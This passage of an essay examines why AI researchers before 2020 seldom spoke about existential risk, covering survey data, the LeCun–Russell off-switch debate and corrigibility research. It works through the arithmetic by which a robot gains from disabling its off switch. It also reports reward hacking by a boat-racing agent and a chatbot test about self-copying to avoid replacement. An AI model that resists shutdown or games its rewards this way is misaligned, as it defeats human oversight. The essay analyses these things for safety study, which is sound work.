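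The eight who stay silent in the first group may also misjudge what their colleagues think. Each hears two colleagues voice concern and may assume that the other seven disagree. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but stay silent because each thinks few others share it. The model does not depend on this, because the eight could know exactly what their colleagues think and still prefer not to be the third to speak up.

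So far the model counts every voice equally, which describes AI in 2014 poorly. Hawking, Musk and Bostrom had all spoken by then. If each had counted as one voice, they would have been enough to prompt all ten researchers to speak up in either version of the example. But a machine learning professor may have given them no weight, because they were not machine learning researchers.

A disreputable supporter might even count against the cause. If one futurist counts as minus one, the total starts below zero, and even the researcher with a threshold of 0 stays quiet. Granovetter's model doesn't require negative counts, but they are a fair way to represent the effect of being associated with disreputable supporters.

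### How much private concern there was

The threshold model shows only that hidden agreement is possible. The main testimony that it existed comes from Hendrycks, whose centre had published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction with hundreds of signatures. In May 2023 he told The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He also said that many people would express concern privately, and that it was a common misconception, "even in the A.I. community", that there were only a handful of doomers.

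That closely matches the standard description of pluralistic ignorance. But Hendrycks had organized the statement and had good reason to suggest that many more people shared its signatories' views. His "coming-out" remark, made in 2023, was about company leaders, not professors. Some of those leaders may have become worried only in the previous few months.

Bengio guessed, laughing, that about 0.1% of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to existential risk, and that perhaps 5% did by late 2023. In the 2016 survey, about 8% of respondents had privately rated work on Russell's problem above other AI research, 80 times his figure for the earlier period. The comparison is rough, because he was joking and a respondent could give that answer after reading one paragraph, without having thought about the subject before. Still, if one of the best-connected people in the field thought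 almost nobody cared, an ordinary professor would have had little reason to expect colleagues to share the concern.

Bengio also discussed taboos among AI researchers in October 2023, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' interview *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio*. The word "taboo" suggests that people held back opinions they had. His remark to Lovely that the risk "was not a subject" fits equally well with a field where hardly anyone had an opinion to share. Probably some researchers kept quiet about their concerns and others had none. Krueger's drinking companions had no opinion to suppress, but the senior colleagues whom Russell described as privately worried presumably did.

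The response to the 2016 survey is some evidence against the theory that pluralistic ignorance, or false beliefs about what colleagues think, was the main obstacle to speaking up. When the survey came out in 2017, any professor could read that 39% of respondents considered Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field. If the theory were right, some senior academics should have felt free to speak over the next two years, but few did. However, the same survey showed that most respondents thought the work could wait, and an anonymous percentage offers much less protection than a colleague who will agree publicly.

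### Whether the messengers deserved it

Many researchers would deny that they were afraid. They thought that the people raising the alarm did poor work, and they said so. LeCun, for example, complained that Kurzweil had written no papers from which anyone could learn how to build AI, and he would presumably have said the same about anybody with that record. On this view, the apparent social penalty was an ordinary professional judgement.

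Some people sympathetic to the concern conceded that its poor reputation was partly deserved. *Thoughts regarding Michael Jordan*, a 2014 blog post, discusses remarks by Jordan, a leading machine learning professor at Berkeley, who had called discussions of the singularity more philosophical than scientific. The blogger kept meeting AI researchers who thought "the singularity folks are just crackpots", and admitted that the community did seem to have more than its fair share of crackpots. But the blogger said this should not stop anyone from approaching the topic with sound arguments.

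The judgement was a reasonable way to decide what to read. A professor who receives several theories of the mind a month from strangers cannot refute each one, and their record is a decent guide to which theories are worth reading. But it is a poor way to decide whether an argument is correct once a competent person has put it clearly. Krueger gives a version that doesn't draw on futurism. Humans used their cognitive abilities to outcompete other species for resources, and many of those species died out, so machines with greater abilities might deprive humans of resources in the same way. A reader can look for faults in this analogy without knowing who first made it.

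Russell's reception is the best evidence here, and it looks more like a group defending its opinion than a fair assessment of credentials. If researchers had only been discounting people with no achievements in AI, they should have listened when the co-author of their textbook made the same case. In Krueger's part of the field, they found a new reason not to listen, namely that Russell belonged to the wrong school.

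Bengio is a partial exception, because he eventually listened. Russell's proposals impressed him at Asilomar in 2017, and Krueger remembers him moving quite quickly from treating the concern as nonsense to calling it valid but not pressing. A better messenger made a difference to him, but not enough for him to warn the public.

Both readings probably hold for many of the same people. Someone can correctly think that Kurzweil is a poor scientist and also be nervous about sounding like him. Sounding like him is embarrassing because colleagues share that judgement.

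### When somebody respected goes first

If senior academics kept quiet because they feared for their reputations, a warning from one of the most respected people in the field should have quickly led others to speak up, even though warnings from Hawking and Musk had not. The effect should have been strongest among people who admired the speaker. Russell had little influence in deep learning, but nobody in that field could accuse Hinton of belonging to the wrong school of AI or of not understanding neural networks.

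Speed alone would not prove much, because researchers might also follow Hinton because they reasonably treat his opinion as evidence. The newcomers' accounts of their own past views would be more informative. Those who had been holding back should report that they were already worried, and some should have friends or old emails to confirm it, whereas those whom Hinton or a new system persuaded should say that they changed their minds.

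Anonymous surveys can also help show whether researchers became more worried or just more willing to speak publicly. If speaking up became less risky for their reputations, public statements would become much more common while anonymous answers stayed about the same. If researchers were becoming more worried, their anonymous answers should show more concern too.

Researchers who never accepted the argument can be expected to keep their view, however respectable the argument becomes. LeCun had been willing to insult a famous futurist in print and to tell the public not to fear the Terminator, so there is little reason to think he was hiding a fear of extinction. A warning from Hinton would make such a fear less embarrassing to admit, but embarrassment was not what kept a professor like LeCun from voicing one.

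## Distrust of arguments without experiments

LeCun and other outspoken critics objected that the case for existential risk consisted of reasoning alone, which is a serious charge in machine learning.

Machine learning researchers mostly settle disagreements with experiments. Someone who thinks a method is better tests it on a benchmark, a shared set of problems, and rivals can repeat the test. Hinton's group won over much of the computer vision field this way in 2012. In a large public contest, their network failed to name the object within five guesses for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Researchers also accept proofs, which any competent reader can check.

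Before 2020 the case for existential risk had little experimental support. There was some evidence that AI systems could pursue goals their designers didn't intend. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. But nobody had seen a system resist a real attempt to shut it down, or gather resources on its own initiative, and it was hard to say what result would have counted against the prediction that one eventually would.

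Researchers also had good reason to distrust arguments with many plausible steps. If each of ten steps independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. Researchers usually find the bad step by running experiments, as they had in the long dispute over neural networks. This objection is weaker if a disaster could happen in several ways, because one failed argument then doesn't rule it out.

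### How AI researchers read Bostrom

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the fullest statement of the case for concern, and it argued mainly from definitions, scenarios and analogies. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, calls the book's opening chapters the best survey he had seen of the possible paths to superhuman intelligence, but rejects most of the rest (*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, 2014).

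Davis objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity and writes differential equations for it, although nobody has a measure of intelligence that works across animals. He argues that making a machine faster only saves time, because the slower machine can do everything the faster one can if its owner is willing to wait. He also doubts that much greater intelligence would bring much greater power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to have the same relation to people that people have to mice, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

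The point about speed is correct but not very reassuring, because people can't always wait. In a conflict, an opponent who thinks ten times as fast as people do gets 100 minutes of thought for every ten they get.

Davis thought the danger was manageable. He proposed choosing a group of admirable dead people and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the machine could not manipulate them. He also wanted an off switch inside the robot, out of its reach, that would cut the power or set off a small grenade. These proposals had no more experimental support than Bostrom's warnings. Both relied on thought experiments, which was probably unavoidable in 2014. Davis was less complacent than his proposals suggest, since he had no objection to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence.

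The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had credited Bostrom with stronger claims than his book makes. For example, Bostrom never says that general intelligence is easy to build or that it could be infinite. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, another review of the book, Brundage also complains that people often mischaracterize Bostrom's ideas.

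Some critics focused on where the idea had come from. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks argued that science fiction, such as Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, had helped to motivate its revival in Bostrom's book (Wilks 2019). That would not make the idea wrong, but a researcher who thought of it as fiction was unlikely to look for evidence.

### Brooks and the phone in the chapel

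The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the case for existential risk from AI was unscientific. Brooks (2017) describes seven mistakes that people make when they predict the future of AI, including one he calls "imagining magic". He accepts that human-level AI is possible in principle but thinks it is much further away than most pundits say.

Brooks imagines a time machine bringing Isaac Newton to a Cambridge chapel today, where somebody hands him an iPhone. Newton sees it glow, play music and do arithmetic, but he does not know how it works, so he cannot tell what its limits are. He might suppose that it will run forever without charging, or that it can turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people make the same mistake about future AI. When he doubts that it would be dangerous, they tell him he does not understand how powerful it will be. No evidence could refute that, so he calls it "a faith-based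 argument, not a scientific argument".

Brooks is right to object to that way of arguing, because someone who answers every proposed safeguard by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it is no longer making a testable claim. But not knowing a machine's limits is also a poor reason to be confident that it will be harmless. In Brooks's own example, as he acknowledges, Newton might not guess that the phone could connect him to people anywhere in the world.

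Brooks wrote that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of paperclips would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Bostrom could agree, because his hypothetical program might understand those problems and still have no reason to stop. Brooks was also making a prediction about machines that did not exist, and he had no experiment to support it.

He also called mathematical proof of safety a vain hope. He pointed out that large teams could not prove a 1,000-line program secure against hackers, and that people had lived alongside horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. If proof is hopeless and experiments have to wait until the dangerous machines exist, nobody could meet his standard of evidence before then.

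One easily checked reason he gave for thinking the danger was remote was that no program in 2017 could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. AI systems now write and correct much longer programs.

### The coffee robot

In September 2019 LeCun posted a link on Facebook to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, his article with Anthony Zador. Russell, Bengio and several others argued with LeCun and Zador in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. "Instrumental convergence" is the technical name for Russell's second condition, that a capable system will try to stay switched on and gather resources whatever its task.

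A commenter named Elliot Olds began by saying that LeCun had never addressed this idea. Russell then gave a toy example as a Markov decision process, a standard model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chances of what happens next and the rewards. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human.

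Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the robot off. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. The best policy is therefore to press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a wish to dominate. Russell said the point "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation".

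Bengio asked LeCun for his response, and LeCun gave five.

| LeCun's reply | What others answered |
|---|---|
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself | Nothing |
| Only a very stupid designer would leave safeguards out of the objective | There are too many exceptions to list, and companies are in a hurry to make money |
| People can add new terms to the objective when bad behavior appears | A system smarter than people might foil the attempt |
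| Any machine is vulnerable to physical attack | Nothing |
| A specialized machine would always defeat a rogue general one | The defending machine would carry weapons and might have a faulty objective too |

The second reply is correct about Russell's example. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty *C* for pressing the button. Pressing it now yields 1 − *C*, so the robot leaves the human alone whenever *C* is larger than *p*, the chance that the human switches it off. If *p* is 1%, a penalty of 0.02 is enough. LeCun compared leaving out such a term to building a car without brakes.

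But the penalty covers only the button. If the robot can also lock the human out of the room without a penalty, it will do so. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute argued more generally that designers could not write every such caveat into an objective. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he suggested that an all-powerful robot need not kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

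Zador also argued that attacking people would be a bad plan because they would retaliate. If retaliation has a chance *r* of stopping the robot, pressing the button yields 1 − *r*, so the robot presses it only if *r* is smaller than *p*. The threat of retaliation protects people well from a weak robot, but *r* presumably falls as robots become more capable.

The argument then moved from coffee to Facebook, LeCun's employer. He mentioned that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his case, because competent people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun found this unremarkable, since the company had corrected the side effects that appeared. He also said that existential threats had to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether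 anyone had designed climate change, and LeCun did not address the example.

Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If failure would kill all 7.7 billion people then alive, a 0.1% chance of failure would mean an expected loss of 7.7 million lives. People could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable.

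LeCun's final defence was methodological. He said that no existing AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained each system in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell answered that his argument applied to any system that optimized a fixed objective, so he did not need to know how a future one would work.

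By the end, the two sides disagreed less. LeCun suggested that both might agree that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective, so people must be able to change it. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective could not be changed. Bengio replied that as systems became more powerful, mistakes would do more damage and leave less time to react.

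Alex Turner, who was then researching the mathematics of power-seeking, reviewed the exchange on his website, TurnTrout. He complained that the participants should have debated how probable it was that seeking power would be the best policy, or that a system would learn to do it. This is a fair criticism of both sides, because neither had evidence about how often power-seeking would occur in realistic systems. Russell had shown that it could occur in one tiny world, and LeCun had shown that a designer could prevent it there. LeCun also had no experiment or proof to support his claim that a specialized machine would win "every time".

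### Whether the critics had met the argument

LeCun understood the argument he rejected, since he summarized it accurately before replying. Davis had read Bostrom's book closely, even if he exaggerated some of its claims. It is much less clear that the average researcher had encountered either the argument or the book.

The 2016 survey's 74 written answers on public misunderstandings give some idea of what ordinary researchers had in mind. AI Impacts sorted the answers into categories, placing some in more than one.

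| Misunderstanding | Answers |
|---|---|
| Underestimating how far away general AI is at the current rate | 13 |
| Thinking AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 |
| Overestimating the state of the art in other ways | 10 |
| Underestimating the distance to general, open-ended abilities | 9 |
| Too much influence from fiction | 7 |
| Expecting AI to make humans obsolete | 7 |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |
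| Thinking AI will go outside its programming | 5 |

The most common complaint was that the public thought AI was more advanced, or closer to human level, than it was. None of the categories concerned a lack of experiments, but the question was about the public's mistakes, not the respondents' own reasons for doubt. Some answers describe a different argument from Russell's. His coffee robot is dangerous because it does exactly what its objective rewards, without going outside its programming or becoming sentient. These respondents may have been correctly criticizing newspaper stories rather than Russell's argument.

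In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Gates found machine learning researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical material by others in their field. If senior academics had the same preferences before 2020, a philosopher's book would have been a poor way to reach them.

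Severin Field used 42 of these interviews to compile a list of common objections, then surveyed other experts about them. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academic researchers, and 9% worked on AI safety. Respondents rated their familiarity with several technical terms and their agreement with nine statements.

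Most respondents (63% overall and 70% of the academics) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

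Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation supports this weakly, since squaring it shows that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The concern may also have come first, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

The safety researchers in the sample could account for the whole correlation. On the five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks were overstated was 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 2.5 points higher than other people's, and the standard deviation of familiarity across the sample was 1.3, the correlation would be about −0.23 even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

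Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about causes. Each participant read one of four randomly chosen passages, including an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* and a news article that did not mention extinction. Participants liked Russell's excerpt best, but none of the passages changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics would be persuaded if they heard the argument. But only 87 people reached this part of the study, or about 22 per passage, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Participants also read for only a few minutes, which is little time to learn about the subject.

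The survey also came too late to measure what professors knew in 2015, though they probably knew no more than those who came after them. Bengio's recollection is better evidence for that period. He told Lovely that if someone had asked him five or ten years earlier whether machines smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have answered that "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". Bengio would have given this answer before he had read much about the subject, unlike LeCun, whose similar second reply came after years of public argument.

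### Acting before the evidence arrives

After changing his mind, Bengio rejected the demand for evidence in its simplest form. When Lovely told him that critics called the risk speculative, he said the objection was dishonest, because humanity has never gone extinct and there are therefore no statistics. People had "no choice but to speculate" about dangerous scenarios and then decide what to do. He understood why colleagues were uneasy, since he could not simulate human behavior and future research the way climate scientists simulate the atmosphere.

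People like Brooks explained at length why they distrusted such speculation, so "dishonest" is too harsh a word for them. Bengio is more patient in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where an imaginary sceptic asks whether anyone could have worked out aircraft safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio says he used to think exactly like this, but he answers that people have proposed controls on dangerous technologies without knowing their exact form, including atomic power in the 1910s.

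He also suggests breaking the risk into parts that people can discuss separately. Let *A* be the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. If it could, let *B* be the chance that someone deliberately gives such a system a catastrophic goal, and *C* the chance that someone makes one autonomous and dangerously misaligned by the way they instruct it. Let *D* be the chance that existing defences then protect us. The risk is roughly

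*A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*).

The formula gives 2.2% when *A* = 0.5, *B* = 0.2, *C* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.9. Somebody who accepts the first three numbers but expects the defences to work only half the time gets 11%. Two people can use the formula to find which guess they disagree about, though it doesn't make any of the guesses more reliable.

In early 1939, physicists disagreed about how to act on such guesses. Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to keep quiet about research that might lead to a nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

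Most machine learning researchers before 2020 were conservative in Fermi's sense of playing down a possibility that had not been demonstrated, which is how scientists normally avoid embarrassing themselves. But within weeks of Fermi's disagreement with Szilard about a nuclear chain reaction, experiments by both men at Columbia University had detected the extra neutrons that one needs. AI researchers had no comparable experiment to settle the argument between LeCun and Russell.

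### Doubts about the numbers

Many critics still think that probabilities of extinction are too flimsy to act on. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, compares acting on them to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. Three of the four, including Richards, belonged to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The comparison is effective against anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but less so against a researcher who puts the risk at 5%, since people routinely insure against much smaller chances.

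Critics say the 5% means very little. Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who signed the 2015 open letter, refused to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from the perspective of someone who already believed in existential risk. For some, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

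Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth knowing whether researchers were worried, and that at least one survey should include the question. She is right, and the answers are good evidence of what researchers were willing to say in private. But as Dietterich pointed out, that does not make them good evidence about the risk itself.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more generally in a 2024 essay that a probability deserves weight in policy if it comes from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a well-tested theory, as with asteroid impacts. They argued that estimates of extinction from AI have neither basis and are only personal judgements expressed as numbers. A forecaster's good record on other questions does not help much, because it almost never tests their estimates for rare events. If 100 independent events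 each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If each has a 0.1% chance, that rises to 90%. So if none of the 100 events happens, this gives little evidence about whether a forecaster who said 1% was more accurate than one who said 0.1%.

This is a strong objection to treating 5% as a measurement. It applies equally to LeCun's confidence that the risk is negligible, and it does not help a government decide what to do when nobody knows the probability. Richards and colleagues offer a more practical set of "checkpoints" at which they would take the risk more seriously. One is an economy in which machines could run the mines, power stations and chip factories without people. An observer could look for these checkpoints, unlike the claims that annoyed Brooks. But they would be of little use if an AI system became dangerous by manipulating people while it still needed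 them.

### What test results should change

If senior researchers held back because there were no experiments, they should have become more concerned once laboratories could put AI systems in situations like the coffee robot's and saw some of them resist being shut down. They should also have cited those tests as a reason for their concern. Some could reasonably reject a badly designed test, but they should then criticize its design and say what better result would persuade them, rather than repeat that the whole subject is science fiction.

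One such argument appears in Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), where a reporter questions Hinton's account of a test in which a chatbot faced replacement. Hinton had concluded that these systems "want to survive like we do". The reporter points out that the chatbot had been told to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered, and that the test materials explained how it might copy itself to another server. In the coffee example, telling the robot that nothing else matters is the same as setting the penalty *C* to zero. The test can therefore show that a real system behaves like Russell's robot under those instructions, but not how often it would do so without them. Hinton defended his conclusion by saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will work out that it needs to survive, which is the argument Russell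 made in 2014.

When researchers changed their minds can help distinguish this explanation from the belief that human-level AI was far off. ChatGPT's fluency was a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but it did not demonstrate that an AI system would resist control. Researchers who were alarmed by ChatGPT's abilities were probably reacting to a shorter timeline. Those who had been waiting for experiments would be expected to change their minds later, when the test results came in.

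## The shortage of problems that could be solved and published

Academics build careers by publishing papers, which requires questions they can answer with available methods. Until about 2016, there were few such questions about existential risk from AI, and even fewer that machine learning researchers would have recognized as part of their field. A professor could accept Russell's argument, find no way to work on the problem, and return to other research, such as speech recognition.

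The shortage of solvable, publishable problems explains why few senior academics did research on existential risk better than it explains why few spoke about it. It is also easier to check than most of the other explanations, because papers have publication dates.

### Hamming's rule

The mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask chemists at Bell Labs why they weren't working on the important problems in their field. But in *You and Your Research*, a talk about why so few scientists do great work, Hamming (1986) said that what makes a problem important is having "a reasonable attack" on it, not the consequences of solving it. Physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody knew how to begin, although success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize.

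The rule is good career advice but a worse guide to what society needs. Suppose a year's work on an ordinary problem has a 10% chance of success, and a year's work on controlling superhuman AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Over thirty years, a researcher can expect three successes from ordinary problems, but has only a 0.03% chance of solving the harder one. The year spent on superhuman AI is still worth more to society if success there matters over 10,000 times as much. Somebody who thinks human survival depends on it could easily believe that, but universities do not hire or promote people for the expected value of their work to society.

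Bengio thought it was hard to design safety mechanisms for systems nobody could yet describe, so controlling superhuman AI seems to have struck him as a problem rather like antigravity, which nobody knew how to work on. Ng had made a similar point when he compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. Bengio also remembers thinking it was good that some people studied AI safety, while he was "quite content" to keep trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

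Scientists normally leave a subject to its specialists, but few people specialized in existential risk from AI, and most machine learning professors would not have read their papers.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on the problem longer than anyone else. Since nobody knew how an advanced AI would work inside, its researchers used logic, probability and decision theory to study idealized agents. They asked, for example, how such an agent should reason about mathematical claims it has not had time to prove, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Burden describes work on existential risk before 2014 as largely theoretical.

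"Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues, is a good example of the institute's approach. It is about designing an agent that lets people shut it down. The obvious method is to give shutdown its own score, but the right score is hard to choose. Suppose an agent expects to score 10 by finishing its task. If a shutdown scores 0, the agent gains by disabling its shutdown button, and if a shutdown scores 20, it gains by alarming people until they press the button.

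A score of exactly 10 for being shut down makes the machine indifferent to the button. But as Burden explains, this indifference gives the machine a reason to take large risks, because it can force a shutdown if they go badly. For example, a gamble that scores 20 or 0 with equal chances averages 10, the same as the safe plan. If the machine can force a shutdown after a bad result, it gets 10 instead of 0, which raises the average to 15, so it prefers the gamble.

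This is a real difficulty, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the paper had no data, no trained network and no benchmark for other researchers to beat. It appeared at an AAAI workshop, and universities give workshop papers much less weight than conference papers when hiring. Machine learning conferences did accept theory, but mostly about algorithms that people used or might soon use. For example, a paper might work out how many examples a method needs to become accurate.

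The off switch was a publishable topic when framed around algorithms that machine learning researchers already used. Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, published on it with Laurent Orseau in 2016 at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established conference, within about a year of the workshop paper. They asked whether interrupting a reinforcement learning system during training would teach it to avoid interruptions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits them with a way to build variants of popular algorithms that do not learn to avoid interruption.

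### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) did the same for a much wider set of questions, listing five research problems it described as "ready for experimentation today". Its six authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and none was a professor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covered accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior caused by a badly chosen objective, careless training or some other mistake in building the system. It illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

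| Problem | How the cleaning robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | People can't check every item, so it throws out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
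| Robustness to distributional shift | It learned to clean offices, and its methods are dangerous on a factory floor |

The section on side effects by Amodei and colleagues restates Russell's point about unconstrained variables almost exactly. A designer can penalize a system for breaking a vase, but can't list everything else it might break. Amodei and colleagues treated this as a problem to work on, whereas LeCun and Russell later argued about it on Facebook without settling it.

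"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested penalizing a robot for any change to its surroundings. The simplest version measures how far a room is from its original state, but a robot with that penalty would also try to stop people from moving furniture. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Even that can fail, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

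Another idea was to limit "empowerment", a measure of how much information an agent's actions could carry into its surroundings. A button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses is either pressed or not pressed, so it counts as a single bit. A robot with access to the button would look almost powerless by this measure.

Each of these failures gave researchers a problem to solve. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small test environments where an agent moves around a grid. Two standard learning algorithms became good at collecting the visible reward but failed when that reward left out something the designers cared about. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cited several earlier papers on side effects alone.

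"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, made the subject publishable partly by setting aside superintelligence, the topic that embarrassed people. It says that discussing extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Setting the topic aside was probably wise, given how other machine learning researchers felt about Bostrom. It also meant that a researcher could spend years on side effects without forming an opinion about human extinction, let alone stating one in public.

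### The off-switch game

Russell's group at Berkeley managed to write ordinary academic papers about the danger. LeCun and others had suggested that a machine would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the dispute over this claim into a mathematical problem. Its four authors included Russell and Pieter Abbeel, a leading researcher in robot learning.

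In their game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. Given a possible action, the robot has three choices: act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human knows which it is, the robot's expected values are

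act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch itself off: 0

let the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone. Asking is worth 4 more than acting because the human prevents an expected harm of 4 (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds for the same reason that free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker.

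Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch because it is certain about its objective. When a human reaches for the switch, the robot sees a threat to the delivery and learns nothing about whether fetching coffee is a good idea. The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain about its objective, so it takes the same gesture as evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

The result depends heavily on the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's best choice for any belief about the action and any rate of human error. In the example above, let *r* be the chance that the human decides correctly. Asking is then worth

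0.6 × 10 × *r* − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − *r*) = 10*r* − 4.

This is more than 2, the value of acting, only if *r* is above 0.6. Since the possible gain and loss are equal here, the robot should ask only if it thinks the human is more likely to be right than it is. This robot should therefore ask a human who is right 90% of the time. But a robot that is 95% sure of its action would expect 9 from acting and 8.5 from asking that human, so it would act without asking. This result is uncomfortable for anyone worried about superhuman AI, which might have good reason to trust its own judgement over ours.

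The robot's confidence may also be misplaced. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programmer's error in describing the possible objectives can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. He would prefer systems whose obedience depends on much less, such as one small module that people have checked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot can learn what people want in some other way, it may disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

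*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. The robot then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational, and a little communication between them can make it defer less often. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) returns to imperfectly rational humans and finds that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

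Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. The analysis also starts from the large assumption that the robot already wants whatever the human wants, and nobody in 2016 knew how to train a neural network to have that goal.

The off-switch game was a long way from being usable as a safety measure, but it was an excellent academic problem. It can be explained in a paragraph, it has a surprising answer, and other researchers could publish papers by changing one assumption at a time.

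### How valuable researchers thought the work was

In its survey, AI Impacts asked how valuable it is to work on Russell's problem today, compared with other problems in AI. The 2022 answers come from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Value of working on it today | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less valuable | 22% | 10% |
| Less valuable | 41% | 30% |
| As valuable as other problems | 28% | 33% |
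| More valuable | 7% | 19% |
| Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% |

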